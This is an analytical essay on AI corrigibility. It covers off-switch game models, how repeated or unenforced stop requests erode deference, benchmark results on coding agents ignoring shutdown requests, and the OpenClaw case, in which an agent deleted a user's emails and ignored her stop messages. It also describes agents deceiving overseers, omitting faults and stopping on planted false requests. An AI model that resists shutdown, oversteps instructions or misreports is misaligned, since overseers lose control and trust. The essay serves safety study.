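They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. Legacy code then runs on both versions, and the user allows modern code only on version 2.0. The average payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Garber and colleagues show that no other policy does as well without communication. So an assistant may do best by sometimes acting without asking, even if it shares the user's goals and the user reasons perfectly.

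If the assistant can truthfully report which code it has, the user allows legacy code on version 1.0 and modern code on version 2.0, and refuses the other two combinations. The average payoff rises to (3 + 5)/4 = 2. The assistant now does best by always waiting, because running legacy code without asking would bring the payoff back down to 7/4.

Garber and colleagues prove that, in their model, whenever the assistant can report everything it has observed, there is a best policy in which it always defers. They also prove that if the user can tell the assistant everything she has observed, there is a best policy in which it never defers. In the File Deletion Game, she could tell the assistant which version she has and let it decide, and the average payoff would again be 2. Both arrangements produce equally good results in the model, but only the first leaves the decision with the user.

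### How a better report can reduce deference

An agent whose reports leave something out can defer less than it would if it couldn't report at all, because the choice to wait is also a signal. In the File Deletion Game without communication, suppose the assistant always runs legacy code at once. When it waits, the user can infer that the code is modern. An agent that can send only a few different messages may need this extra signal to make the best use of them.

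The following example adapts one by Garber and colleagues. A housing agent knows whether a job needs roofing, wiring or painting, and its overseer knows which contractor is on call. The agent can book the on-call contractor itself or wait for the overseer to decide. All twelve combinations of job and contractor are equally likely, and not booking is worth 0.

| Contractor on call | Roofing job | Wiring job | Painting job |
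|---|---|---|---|
| Roofer | +5 | −10 | −2 |
| Electrician | −10 | +5 | −2 |
| Painter | −10 | −10 | +3 |
| General builder | +10 | +10 | +10 |

If the agent can't report the job, it should always wait. The overseer then books only the general builder, and the average payoff is 30/12 = 2.5. Booking painting jobs without asking would lower the average slightly, to 29/12.

Now suppose the agent can send one of two codes. The best policy is to use one code for roofing and the other for wiring, and to book painting jobs without asking. The overseer can then match roofers to roofs and electricians to wiring, and a mistake with a painting job lowers the payoff only a little. The average payoff is 39/12 = 3.25. If the agent always waited, two of the three kinds of job would have to share a code, and the best possible average would be 38/12, or about 3.17.

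With a third code for painting, the agent can report every job, so it should always wait again. The average payoff rises to 43/12, or about 3.58. As the number of available messages goes from one to two to three, the share of jobs on which the agent defers goes from 100% to 67% and back to 100%. (These payoffs differ from Garber and colleagues' own, which leave the agent with two messages indifferent between acting alone on the third kind of case and always waiting.)

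Giving the overseer more information can also make an agent defer less. In a variant of the File Deletion Game, the operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. When the user sees only the first digit, the assistant does best by always waiting for her decision, and the average payoff is 1. When she sees the full number, the payoff rises to 4/3, but the assistant runs one of its two kinds of code without asking. Garber and colleagues find that giving the assistant less information can also reduce deference, and that such effects can occur even if the user infers nothing from the assistant's waiting.

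In all these games, better communication never lowers the best average payoff. An overseer who cares only about that payoff should welcome it even when the agent consults her less. Garber and colleagues caution that the payoffs may leave out some of what people want. The housing overseer may have a duty to approve every booking, or may want to stay in practice. If she wants the agent to defer every time, a partial improvement in its reports may not be enough, and she should ask for a category that covers the cases it now handles alone.

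### An agent with different goals

The models in Hadfield-Menell et al., Garber et al. and Benavoli et al. make strong assumptions. Each covers a single decision, so the agent can't learn from a series of stops. They also assume that if the agent waits and the overseer says stop, the action doesn't happen. Garber et al. further assume that asking the overseer doesn't lower either side's payoff, and that both sides know the rules and payoffs. The most important assumption is that the agent and the overseer want the same outcome.

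Suppose instead that the housing agent is opportunistic and gains 5 whenever evening repairs go ahead, whether or not they are good for the city. It gets 5 by acting but expects only 4 from waiting for a perfect overseer, because she would stop the change one time in five. Her better judgement therefore gives this agent a reason to avoid her, though it gave the cooperative agent a reason to wait.

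If this agent can deceive her, it may still wait. When a lie is certain to win her approval, waiting is also worth 5, and by waiting the agent looks as deferential as a faithful one. So even if an agent asks permission every time, its overseer can't conclude that it accepts her control unless she can also check what it tells her.

When the assistant and the user have different goals, the user also has less reason to believe the report that made deference worthwhile in the File Deletion Game. The assistant's message in that game was cheap talk, and the user could believe it because the assistant had nothing to gain by lying. If the assistant gained whenever any code ran, it would have a reason to tell a user with version 2.0 that legacy code is modern, and she could no longer simply believe its reports.

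### An agent that is sincerely wrong

An agent can also fail to defer because it is mistaken about what the overseer wants. Carey (2017) examines this case in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a machine tries to serve a person whose preferences it has to infer.

In Carey's example, the machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one. The risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on the human's preferences. Only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, so the machine calculates +54 where the true value is −50. It doesn't consider that its formula could be wrong.

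A machine with the error always chooses the risky action, since both 2 and 54 are more than 1. It can learn the human's preferences from her instructions, but its formula gives the risky action a higher value either way. In 5% of all cases, the risky action loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever she tells the machine to do.

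Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty machine learns from the stop instruction but still calculates that continuing is better than stopping. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply here, because it holds only if the agent's beliefs about the value of its actions are sound.

An honest report might reveal the error. If the machine said it expected a gain of 54, the human would know at once that something was wrong. But knowing this would help her only if the machine then stopped when she told it to, and the error that its report would reveal also makes it ignore her.

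Carey shows that the result improves if the machine is hard-coded to obey a stop instruction. The human orders the safe action, then orders a stop if the machine starts the risky one. This earns 1 in the 90% of cases where the machine works properly and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.9. However, the faulty machine will avoid the situation in which the stop instruction works if it can, and the large losses then return.

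Two obvious remedies for this also fail. A large reward for shutting down makes even a sound machine shut itself down instead of doing useful work. A reward that exactly compensates the machine for being stopped works if avoiding the button leaves it worse off, but not if avoiding the button brings even a slight gain, perhaps from reusing the button's parts. Carey would prefer a small, separate shutdown module that is simple enough for engineers to verify and works even when the rest of the system contains serious errors, though the machine would also need a reason to keep the module in place.

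### An overseer who asks at the right time

If obedience is built in, safety depends on whether the overseer requests a stop when one is needed. Carey and Everitt set three conditions that together guarantee that an agent does no harm on average:

1. It is obedient, so it shuts down whenever the human requests it.
2. It ensures that she is vigilant, so she requests shutdown whenever that is better in expectation.
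3. It is cautious, meaning that shutting it down is never worse on average than a neutral outcome.

Such an agent is called "shutdown instructable". The proof has two cases, which depend on what the human knows when she decides. If continuing is worse in expectation than stopping, she requests a stop and the agent obeys. Otherwise, letting it continue is at least as good in expectation as stopping it. The average result is therefore no worse than always shutting the agent down, and the third condition ensures that always shutting it down is at least neutral.

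Obedience depends on what the agent does as well as what it says in reply. Carey and Everitt's main example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking, which could agree to end a conversation and then open a new window to continue it. Under their definition, a system has shut down only if any agents it created have also shut down.

The second condition makes the agent partly responsible for what the human knows. Vigilance depends on whether the overseer's decision, made with the information she has, is right given what the agent will actually do. If the housing agent hides a fault and the overseer lets it continue when she should have stopped it, she isn't vigilant, however reasonable her decision seemed to her. The agent has broken the condition even if it would have instantly obeyed an order to stop.

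The earlier example of 1,000 cities shows how much honest reports are worth. Without reports, every vigilant overseer stops her agent, so the average value is 0. If the agents report all but 5% of their faults, 905 cities can let them continue. Of these, 900 gain 1 each and five lose 50 each, so the average over all 1,000 cities is 0.65. With perfect reports, it would be 0.9.

The city that dismissed its clerks fails the third condition, because without them it loses 4 when it stops the agent. Even with a vigilant overseer and an obedient agent, the city might be worse off than if it had never used the agent.

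Carey and Everitt point out that these conditions don't rule out all manipulation. An agent could cure cancer while manipulating someone into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant human would still let it continue if the overall result was good enough. Their definition also applies to an agent together with a particular human, so if the housing department replaces its overseer with someone who doesn't understand the reports, the same agent may no longer meet it.

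### Ranking deference and truthfulness above the task

The off-switch game gives an agent a reason to defer only when it expects deference to produce better results. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes making deference a goal in itself and ranking it above the task. The agent has five goals, and a higher one always takes priority:

1. It waits for the human's decision.
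2. It keeps the off switch working.
3. It sends only true messages.
4. It avoids changes that remove future options.
5. It does its task well.

Each goal has its own score, and the agent maximises their weighted sum. Waiting scores +1 on the first goal, while acting alone or switching itself off scores −1. To keep the task from outweighing deference, Nayebi requires large gaps between the weights. If w₁ to w₅ are the weights and task payoffs lie between −B and B, one condition is

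w₁ > w₃ + w₄/2 + B × w₅

In the File Deletion Game, B is 5. If truthfulness, caution and the task have weights of 12, 11 and 1, the weight on deference must be more than 22.5. If it is 23, the agent loses 46 points by acting alone instead of waiting. It could gain at most 45 in return (24 on truthfulness, 11 on caution and 10 on the task), so it waits whatever it believes about the code.

Nayebi proves that in a single decision, the best policy for such an agent is always to wait, keep the switch working and send only true messages. This holds whatever information each side has and however often the human makes mistakes. The result removes both the paradox in which a better channel reduces deference and the limit of 1/3 on the overseer's error rate.

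But the agent also defers when it shouldn't. If the housing overseer is wrong half the time, waiting is worth 4 − 6 × 0.5 = 1, while acting would be worth 2. If she is wrong more than two thirds of the time, waiting has negative value. Nayebi shows that deference alone can't guarantee a good result, but proves that the human does not lose on average if she is vigilant and shutting down is at least neutral. These are Carey and Everitt's second and third conditions, so the guarantee still depends on an overseer who has the information to intervene at the right time.

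The truthfulness goal supplies only some of that information. A message scores +1 if every sentence in it is true of the world and of what the agent has observed. An agent that sends no message also scores +1, because it has said nothing false. In the File Deletion Game, silence would leave the average payoff at 1. The assistant reports the code type only because the user's knowing it helps with the task, which is the assistant's lowest-ranked goal.

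If the task goal is wrong, the agent may choose which true statements to make based on that goal. A housing agent that wants to close tickets could truthfully describe 30 quick repairs and leave out the damp flat whose repair they delayed. It would wait for approval and tell no lies, but the overseer would approve the wrong ranking. Nayebi's truthfulness score covers only the world and the agent's observations, so it provides no direct information about the agent's goals.

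The score also measures accuracy rather than honesty. An agent that repeats a false statement it believes scores −1, just as it would for a lie. This could encourage the agent to stay silent about anything it hasn't observed directly, including early suspicions that an overseer would want to hear.

Developers would have to train the agent to estimate these scores, and its estimates would contain errors. Nayebi proves an upper limit on how often such an agent acts alone, lies or takes an incautious action. The limit depends on the size of the errors and the gaps between the weights. With the weights above, and in the case most favourable to the caution goal, an error of 0.01 in the total score gives a limit of about 9%, even if the agent plans perfectly. The real failure rate could be much lower, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

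The ranking partly answers Carey's objection. Because deference outweighs the task, a sign error in the task score no longer makes the agent ignore a stop, though a sign error in the deference score still would. Developers therefore have to get a narrower part of the system right, which is easier to test than a complete account of what people want.

Nayebi extends the results to agents that make many decisions and create other agents. He proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent will ever break the conditions after an attacker has modified it. Developers can check such an agent only over a limited period. An overseer who suspects tampering can't rely on the original proof or on the honest reports the agent sent before the attack.

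## What happens when requests to stop are repeated

The off-switch models treat each decision as the only one. But an overseer who works with an agent for a year may stop it dozens of times, sometimes by mistake. The agent can learn from each stop how good her judgement is and what happens if it carries on.

### What a stop request tells the agent

Suppose the housing agent again wants to move routine repairs to the evening. It thinks the change is worth +5 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2, and that the overseer judges such changes wrongly one time in ten. Acting is worth 2 on average, so the agent would go ahead if the overseer said nothing, but she tells it to stop.

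Out of 1,000 such changes, she would stop 80 of the 800 good ones and 180 of the 200 bad ones. So 180 of her 260 stops, or 69%, are of bad changes, and carrying on after a stop is worth −5.4 on average. The agent still wants the same outcome, but her request has changed its view of how to achieve it.

The agent learns more from a request if she can express how worried she is. Suppose she issues a stop marked urgent for half of all bad changes and 1% of good ones. Then 93% of her urgent stops concern a bad change, compared with 53% of her ordinary ones. If she marked every stop as urgent, the agent would learn nothing from the label.

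Thorstad uses this effect to answer a well-known argument that agents will resist shutdown. Elliott Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) proves three theorems which suggest that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to keep a shutdown button from being pressed, or to get it pressed, even when they must give up something else to do so. In the theorem that Thorstad examines, an agent reliably tries to keep the button unpressed if it prefers what it expects to happen that way. Thorstad objects that nobody in the theorem has asked the agent to stop. He compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it has found on a walk than leave it, but drops it when told to.

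Thorstad thinks a request to stop changes the agent's preferences in two ways. First, it is a credible sign that continuing could end very badly. He has existential catastrophes in mind, where even a small increase in the chance of disaster can outweigh everything the agent hoped to gain. Second, an agent that cares about respecting people's wishes will distinguish between continuing when nobody has objected and continuing after being told to stop, even if the results are the same. One of Thornley's conditions rules out the second, because it requires that the agent not care in itself whether it interfered with the button.

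In everyday work, respect for the overseer's wishes may matter more than the evidence. She might stop the agent because a budget has run out or because she needs the crews elsewhere, and such a request isn't evidence about whether evening repairs are a good idea.

Both effects depend on the agent caring what the overseer wants. An opportunistic agent that gains 5 whenever the change goes ahead learns from her request only that she may be about to intervene. Thorstad accepts that someone could defend Thornley's conclusion by assuming that agents will be badly confused about human preferences, or largely unconcerned with them, even after an emphatic request. He replies that this assumption needs its own defence and goes far beyond the claim that agents won't always do what we want.

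He is right that the theorem doesn't show that agents are so unconcerned. But his reply doesn't show that any particular agent cares, which is what the housing overseer needs to know. Caring may not be enough either, since the machine with the sign error in Carey's example learned from the stop instruction and still calculated that it should continue.

### How mistaken stops weaken the next one

A request to stop is good evidence only if the overseer usually judges well. In the evening-repairs example, a cooperative agent does better by ignoring the overseer once her error rate exceeds 1/3, the limit derived in the previous section. The agent has to estimate that rate from experience.

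Suppose the agent starts with a Beta(1,9) belief about her error rate. Beta distributions are a standard way to represent uncertainty about a rate, and this one is roughly equivalent to having seen one wrong decision and nine right ones. The agent adds one to the first number each time it judges one of her decisions wrong, and one to the second each time it judges one right. Its estimate of her error rate is the first number divided by the sum of the two.

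| Stops in a row that the agent judges mistaken | Estimated error rate | Value of waiting for her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/10 (10%) | 3.40 |
| 1 | 2/11 (18%) | 2.91 |
| 2 | 3/12 (25%) | 2.50 |
| 3 | 4/13 (31%) | 2.15 |
| 4 | 5/14 (36%) | 1.86 |

Acting alone is worth 2, so after the fourth stop the agent concludes that it should bypass her. Its goal is still to do what is best by her standards.

This agent gives up on her too quickly. It treats mistaken stops as evidence that she also lets bad changes through, which doesn't follow. If it estimated the two kinds of error separately, with the same starting belief about each, it would reach the limit only after seven mistaken stops. It may also be ignoring her correct decisions. If she had correctly approved six other changes over the same period, its estimate after four mistaken stops would be 5/20, or 25%, and it would still wait.

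A more serious weakness is that the agent judges which stops were mistaken. When she stops a change, nobody finds out how it would have turned out, so the agent can judge the stop only by its own opinion of the plan, which she has already overruled.

An overseer who is wrong one time in ten makes 80 mistaken stops out of every 260. An agent that judged her stops perfectly would find four given stops all mistaken less than 1% of the time. If it also took half of her correct stops for mistakes, the chance would be 18%. If it took all of them for mistakes, it would judge any four stops mistaken. An agent with the wrong goal is especially likely to make this error, because a stop that protects the overseer's aims looks like a mistake when judged by different aims. It could therefore be the first to decide that her stops no longer count, even though it is the agent she most needs to stop.

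To prevent this, she can have someone else settle the disputed cases. For example, she could allow evening repairs in one street for two weeks while clerks record how many tenants are at home. The agent would then learn from the trial's result instead of its own confidence in the plan.

Repeated requests about the same plan, however, can strengthen the evidence against it. If the overseer reviews the plan again and independently reaches the same decision, the chance that it is bad rises from 69% to 95%, but if she only repeats her first decision, the chance stays at 69%. The second request gives the agent no reason to trust her less in either case.

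### Obedience as a fixed policy

An agent could instead obey every request to stop, whatever it thinks of the overseer's record, but this can lead to worse results when her judgement is poor. *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that when a person's orders are imperfect, a robot that infers what she wants can do better than one that follows her orders literally. But the robot's performance suffers when its model of what she cares about is wrong. The paper suggests a middle ground in which robots decide when to obey but err on the side of obedience.

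The evening-repairs example shows why an agent might err on that side. Suppose the agent has concluded that the overseer is wrong more than a third of the time. If the agent is right and her true error rate is 40%, obeying is worth 1.6 and acting alone is worth 2, so obeying loses 0.4 per decision. If the agent is wrong and her true error rate is 10%, obeying is worth 3.4, so acting alone loses 1.4. The agent should act on its conclusion only if it is more than 78% sure that it is right. An agent that has judged every disputed stop itself has little basis for such confidence.

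Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, calls a related problem "fully updated deference". An agent that defers because it is unsure what people want has a reason to do so only while they can still tell it something useful. Once it has learned all it can from them, it acts on its best estimate. In the off-switch example, the gain from waiting fell from 2 to 0 as the agent's confidence rose from 80% to 100%. If the agent's method of learning was flawed, it will end up confident and wrong, and by then it will have no reason to let anyone correct it.

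An agent with a fixed policy of obeying requests to stop will obey the fiftieth as it did the first. It can still object by stopping and reporting, "I think this is the fourth stop this month that was a mistake", and the overseer could then look into the four cases. If it carried on instead, she would have to take its word that stopping was a mistake.

Developers still have to build an agent that follows such a policy reliably. The agent also has to identify whose requests to obey, or anyone who can message it can stop its work.

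### Requests that nobody enforces

An opportunistic agent has no interest in what a stop request reveals about the overseer's wishes, but it may care what she does if it ignores her. Let g be what it gains by continuing after a request, h the chance that she enforces a request it ignores, and P the penalty when she does. An agent that weighs consequences complies at once only if

hP ≥ g

With g = 1 and P = 5, she has to enforce at least 20% of ignored requests. If she enforces only 10%, the agent expects to gain 1 and lose 0.5 by ignoring her, so it carries on.

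The agent also has to estimate h. Suppose it starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so its first estimate is 1/2. After it has seen k requests ignored without consequence, its estimate is 1/(k + 2). This is exactly 20% after three ignored requests and about 17% after four, when the next request is no longer enough to stop it. An agent that began by obeying could get this evidence by accident, perhaps by finishing a job after a late message and finding that nothing happened.

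Predictable enforcement teaches the agent to delay. If the overseer never enforces the first two requests and always enforces the third, h is 0 for the first two and 1 for the third. The agent keeps working through the first two requests and stops at the third, by which time it may have sent the crews two more bad rankings. Random enforcement would avoid this, as random checks do for hidden mistakes. However, an ignored request is usually much easier to notice than a hidden mistake, so the overseer has less reason to randomize enforcement.

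She can also reduce g by letting the agent save its work and resume later. If stopping means losing a half-finished ranking, the agent has a lot to gain by carrying on. With its work saved, g might fall from 1 to 0.2, and enforcing 4% of ignored requests would be enough.

Training could produce similar delays even in a language model that doesn't weigh consequences, if agents that finished their task after a stop request scored higher than those that stopped. It is safer if the overseer can enforce a stop whatever the agent's motives, for example by cutting off its access to the booking system.

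Needless stops can also make the overseer less credible to a cooperative agent. Suppose the agent has reviewed its own work and puts the chance of a serious fault this week at 0.5%. The overseer stops it in every faulty week and in some sound weeks too. With the same stakes as before, V = 1 and L = 50, stopping is right if the chance of a fault is at least 1.96%.

| Share of sound weeks in which she stops it | Chance of a fault, given a stop | Better choice for the agent |
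|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33% | Stop |
| 5% | 9.1% | Stop |
| 20% | 2.5% | Stop |
| 25% | 2.0% | About equal |
| 50% | 1.0% | Continue |

If she stops the agent in 5% of sound weeks, ten out of eleven of her stops are false alarms, and the agent should still obey them. The possible harm is so much larger than the gain that even weak evidence of a fault is enough to justify stopping. When the stakes are low, the agent should tolerate far fewer false alarms. If a fault would do only as much harm as a sound week does good, this agent should obey only if she stops it in no more than about 0.5% of sound weeks.

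### How agents respond to a single request

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested whether current agents stop when told to. They took recordings of coding agents at work, cut each one off at a chosen point and inserted a request to stop. They used 50 tasks from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (problems from real software projects), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (the real programming sessions that Yang and colleagues used). They ran 63,000 tests, covering seven models, six versions of the request and ten positions in each recording.

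The agent could stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or ask for a check of the request's digital signature to confirm that it came from the trusted operator. Biyani and colleagues counted a response as non-compliant if the agent postponed, refused or issued further commands for its task. They didn't let it carry out those commands.

| Non-compliance | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
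|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 0.8% | 3.6% | 1.4% |

These rates are low for a single request, but an overseer may send many. If responses were independent, an overseer who sent 30 requests in a year would have a 34% chance of seeing at least one ignored at the 1.4% rate, and an 85% chance at Qwen's 6.1%.

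Compliance varied with the wording of the request and was highest when agents were told that the requesting team had cancelled the task. Qwen failed to comply with 18.2% of plain instructions to stop in SWE-chat, and Kimi with 7.4% of requests that cited a production emergency. Among the non-compliant responses to plain instructions in SWE-chat with a usable label, 46% accepted the request without asking for more time but used the command for postponing it. Those agents seem to have picked the wrong command, so they may not have been resisting.

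Agents may also behave differently if they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other AI models estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The average estimate was about 0.95 or higher for the two benchmarks and 0.79 for SWE-chat, close to the 0.81 for transcripts from real use. This makes the SWE-chat results more credible as a guide to ordinary work, although it doesn't show whether the tested agents recognised a test.

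### Letting the agent check who sent the request

In earlier runs on the two benchmarks, the request arrived as plain text and the agent could not verify it. On Terminal-Bench, non-compliance was 47.5% for Qwen and 23.0% for Claude Fable 5, compared with 11.7% and 0% when the agents could check the signature.

The published comparison exaggerates the benefit, because the scoring rules differed. Without the check, any response that failed to stop counted as non-compliant. With the check, an empty or garbled response that contained no work on the task didn't count. Comparing all failures to stop is fairer:

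| Failures to stop on Terminal-Bench 2 | Check available | No check |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% |
| All seven | 9.7% | 17.3% |

On this measure, agents with the check failed to stop a little over half as often as those without it. On SWE-bench, the failure rates were 3.2% with the check and 6.6% without it. DeepSeek did much worse on Terminal-Bench when the check was available, possibly because the longer instructions gave it more ways to produce an invalid response. An overseer who adds a verification step should therefore test whether the agent can use it.

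Some agents confirmed that a request was genuine and still didn't comply. In SWE-chat, 60.8% of non-compliant responses came after the agent had confirmed the request. That figure is high mainly because agents checked most requests there. The published rates imply that agents disobeyed about 1.1% of the SWE-chat requests they had confirmed and 2.0% of those they hadn't. On Terminal-Bench, the corresponding figures were 0.9% and 6.0%. Agents chose whether to check, so the difference doesn't show that checking made them more obedient.

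Agents can also make the opposite mistake of stopping when nobody with authority has asked them to. Biyani and colleagues hid a false stop request in files and query results that agents read during Terminal-Bench tasks. In 32 attempts per model, Gemini stopped 26 times, Grok 15, GPT-5.6 Sol 12, Kimi and DeepSeek five each, Claude Fable 5 once and Qwen never. The three models that stopped most often for false requests had rarely ignored genuine ones, while Qwen had ignored the most.

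In the housing case, a tenant could write in a repair request that the head of department had ordered an emergency halt. An agent that obeyed would leave the whole city's repairs unranked. A signature check should help the agent tell real requests to stop from false ones, but Biyani and colleagues planted false requests only in runs without the check, so they didn't test how well it works.

### The reasons agents gave

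Biyani and colleagues also had an AI model sort the non-compliant responses by the reason the agent gave. The researchers warn that these self-reports don't establish the agents' motives.

| Stated reason | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request seems suspicious | 7.8% | 38.6% | 20.7% |
| The task comes first | 12.0% | 22.0% | 25.8% |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
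| None | 52.1% | 23.9% | 9.1% |

An agent that doubts a request could check its signature. Qwen gave most of the responses on Terminal-Bench that called the request suspicious, but it rarely used the check in those responses. This casts some doubt on whether suspicion was its real reason. But Qwen disobeyed only 1.8% of the requests it had confirmed on Terminal-Bench, compared with 28.7% of the others, which is consistent with real suspicion. Researchers could test this by attaching proof of the sender to a random subset of requests. If suspicion was the real reason, Qwen should comply much more often when it has the proof.

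The agents' claim that their work was nearly finished fits the timing better. On SWE-bench, agents gave this reason more often towards the end of a recording, and DeepSeek's non-compliance rose from 1.6% in the first tenth of a recording to 6.1% in the last. In one case, Kimi confirmed that a scheduled shutdown was genuine but postponed it because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". An overseer could remove this reason by letting agents save their work before they stop.

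Other agents misunderstood the request. In one version, the agent was told that 95% of the budget had been used and that it should stop. Kimi treated this as a deadline and wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

Biyani and colleagues point out that their tests would rate an agent as fully compliant even if it manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop. An overseer therefore needs to know the agent's missed-admission rate as well as how it responds to a request. The tests also cover only goals given in the agents' instructions, and an agent might resist more when pursuing a goal it acquired in training.

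### How much clearer instructions help

Earlier results had suggested much stronger resistance. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told each model partway through that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad's review of the experiment, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

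The models had received a task but no instruction about whether shutdown should take priority over it. When Schlatter and colleagues told them to comply with shutdown requests, the rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the instruction added that models should comply even if this interfered with the task, and in 2% when it said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

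Google DeepMind's interpretability team then repeated the experiment with clearer instructions. Thorstad reports that the resistance disappeared in the three leading models they tested, even when the team told the models that they would be wiped and replaced. If the models had been trying to preserve themselves, that information should have made them resist more. The results fit better with the explanation that the models were unsure whether to finish the task or obey the shutdown instruction.

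Thorstad concludes that the experiment gives little support to fears of catastrophe. It covered one task in which nobody could be hurt, and most of the resistance that remained after clearer instructions came from one model, which are good reasons not to generalise. But a housing overseer can't anticipate every conflict between a task and a stop request, and an agent that stops only when told that stop requests take priority may carry on in a case she didn't foresee. She should state that priority in the agent's standing instructions, then test whether the agent follows it in situations the instructions don't mention.

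Neither experiment measures how an agent responds to a long series of requests, because each ShutdownMod trial contains one request and the maths experiment announced one shutdown. A test of repetition would keep the same agent, or at least its memory, through many requests and vary what happened after each one. In some runs, the overseer's stops would be mistaken, and an agent that was losing confidence in her judgement should comply less. In others, the stops would be justified but nobody would enforce them, and an agent that was learning it could ignore them without consequence should comply less.

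### The OpenClaw case

In a case from February 2026, several requests failed in a row. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using OpenClaw to sort her email. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people control through messaging apps. Yue had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved, but it started deleting emails anyway.

Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts on his blog and describes her screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands to delete emails. Yue wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on.

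She blamed compaction, in which agent software shortens an earlier part of a conversation to make room for more. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost her original instruction. This would explain why it began deleting without permission, but not why it ignored three messages she sent afterwards.

A change to the software suggests one possible reason. According to its release notes, the version of OpenClaw (2026) numbered 24 February, the day after Willison's post, expanded the list of phrases that stop the agent when sent on their own, with additions including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that". If these phrases weren't on the list before, the software may have passed two of Yue's messages to the agent as ordinary text instead of halting it. The notes don't mention her case, so the connection is an inference. If it is correct, the failure lay partly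 in the stop mechanism, and the case is weaker evidence about the agent's willingness to obey.

The published accounts rest on Yue's own posts and screenshot. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* attributes the account to her, and its title says only that the agent "reportedly tried" to delete her emails. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, quotes the researcher Kate Crawford making a stronger claim at a conference, that the agent had deleted Yue's entire inbox.

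Ahmed reports that Yue called her part in it a "rookie mistake". She had first tried the agent on a small test inbox, where it worked well for weeks and gained her trust, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. The test inbox was too small to trigger the compaction that caused the trouble, and the test gave her no evidence that she could stop the agent from her phone. The housing overseer could check whether her stop requests work by sending one during a harmless job from every device she might have to use.

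The agent reportedly admitted afterwards that it had broken Yue's instruction. By then she had its commands on her screen, so denying it would have gained the agent nothing. Its admission is therefore poor evidence that it would admit to a deletion she hadn't noticed.
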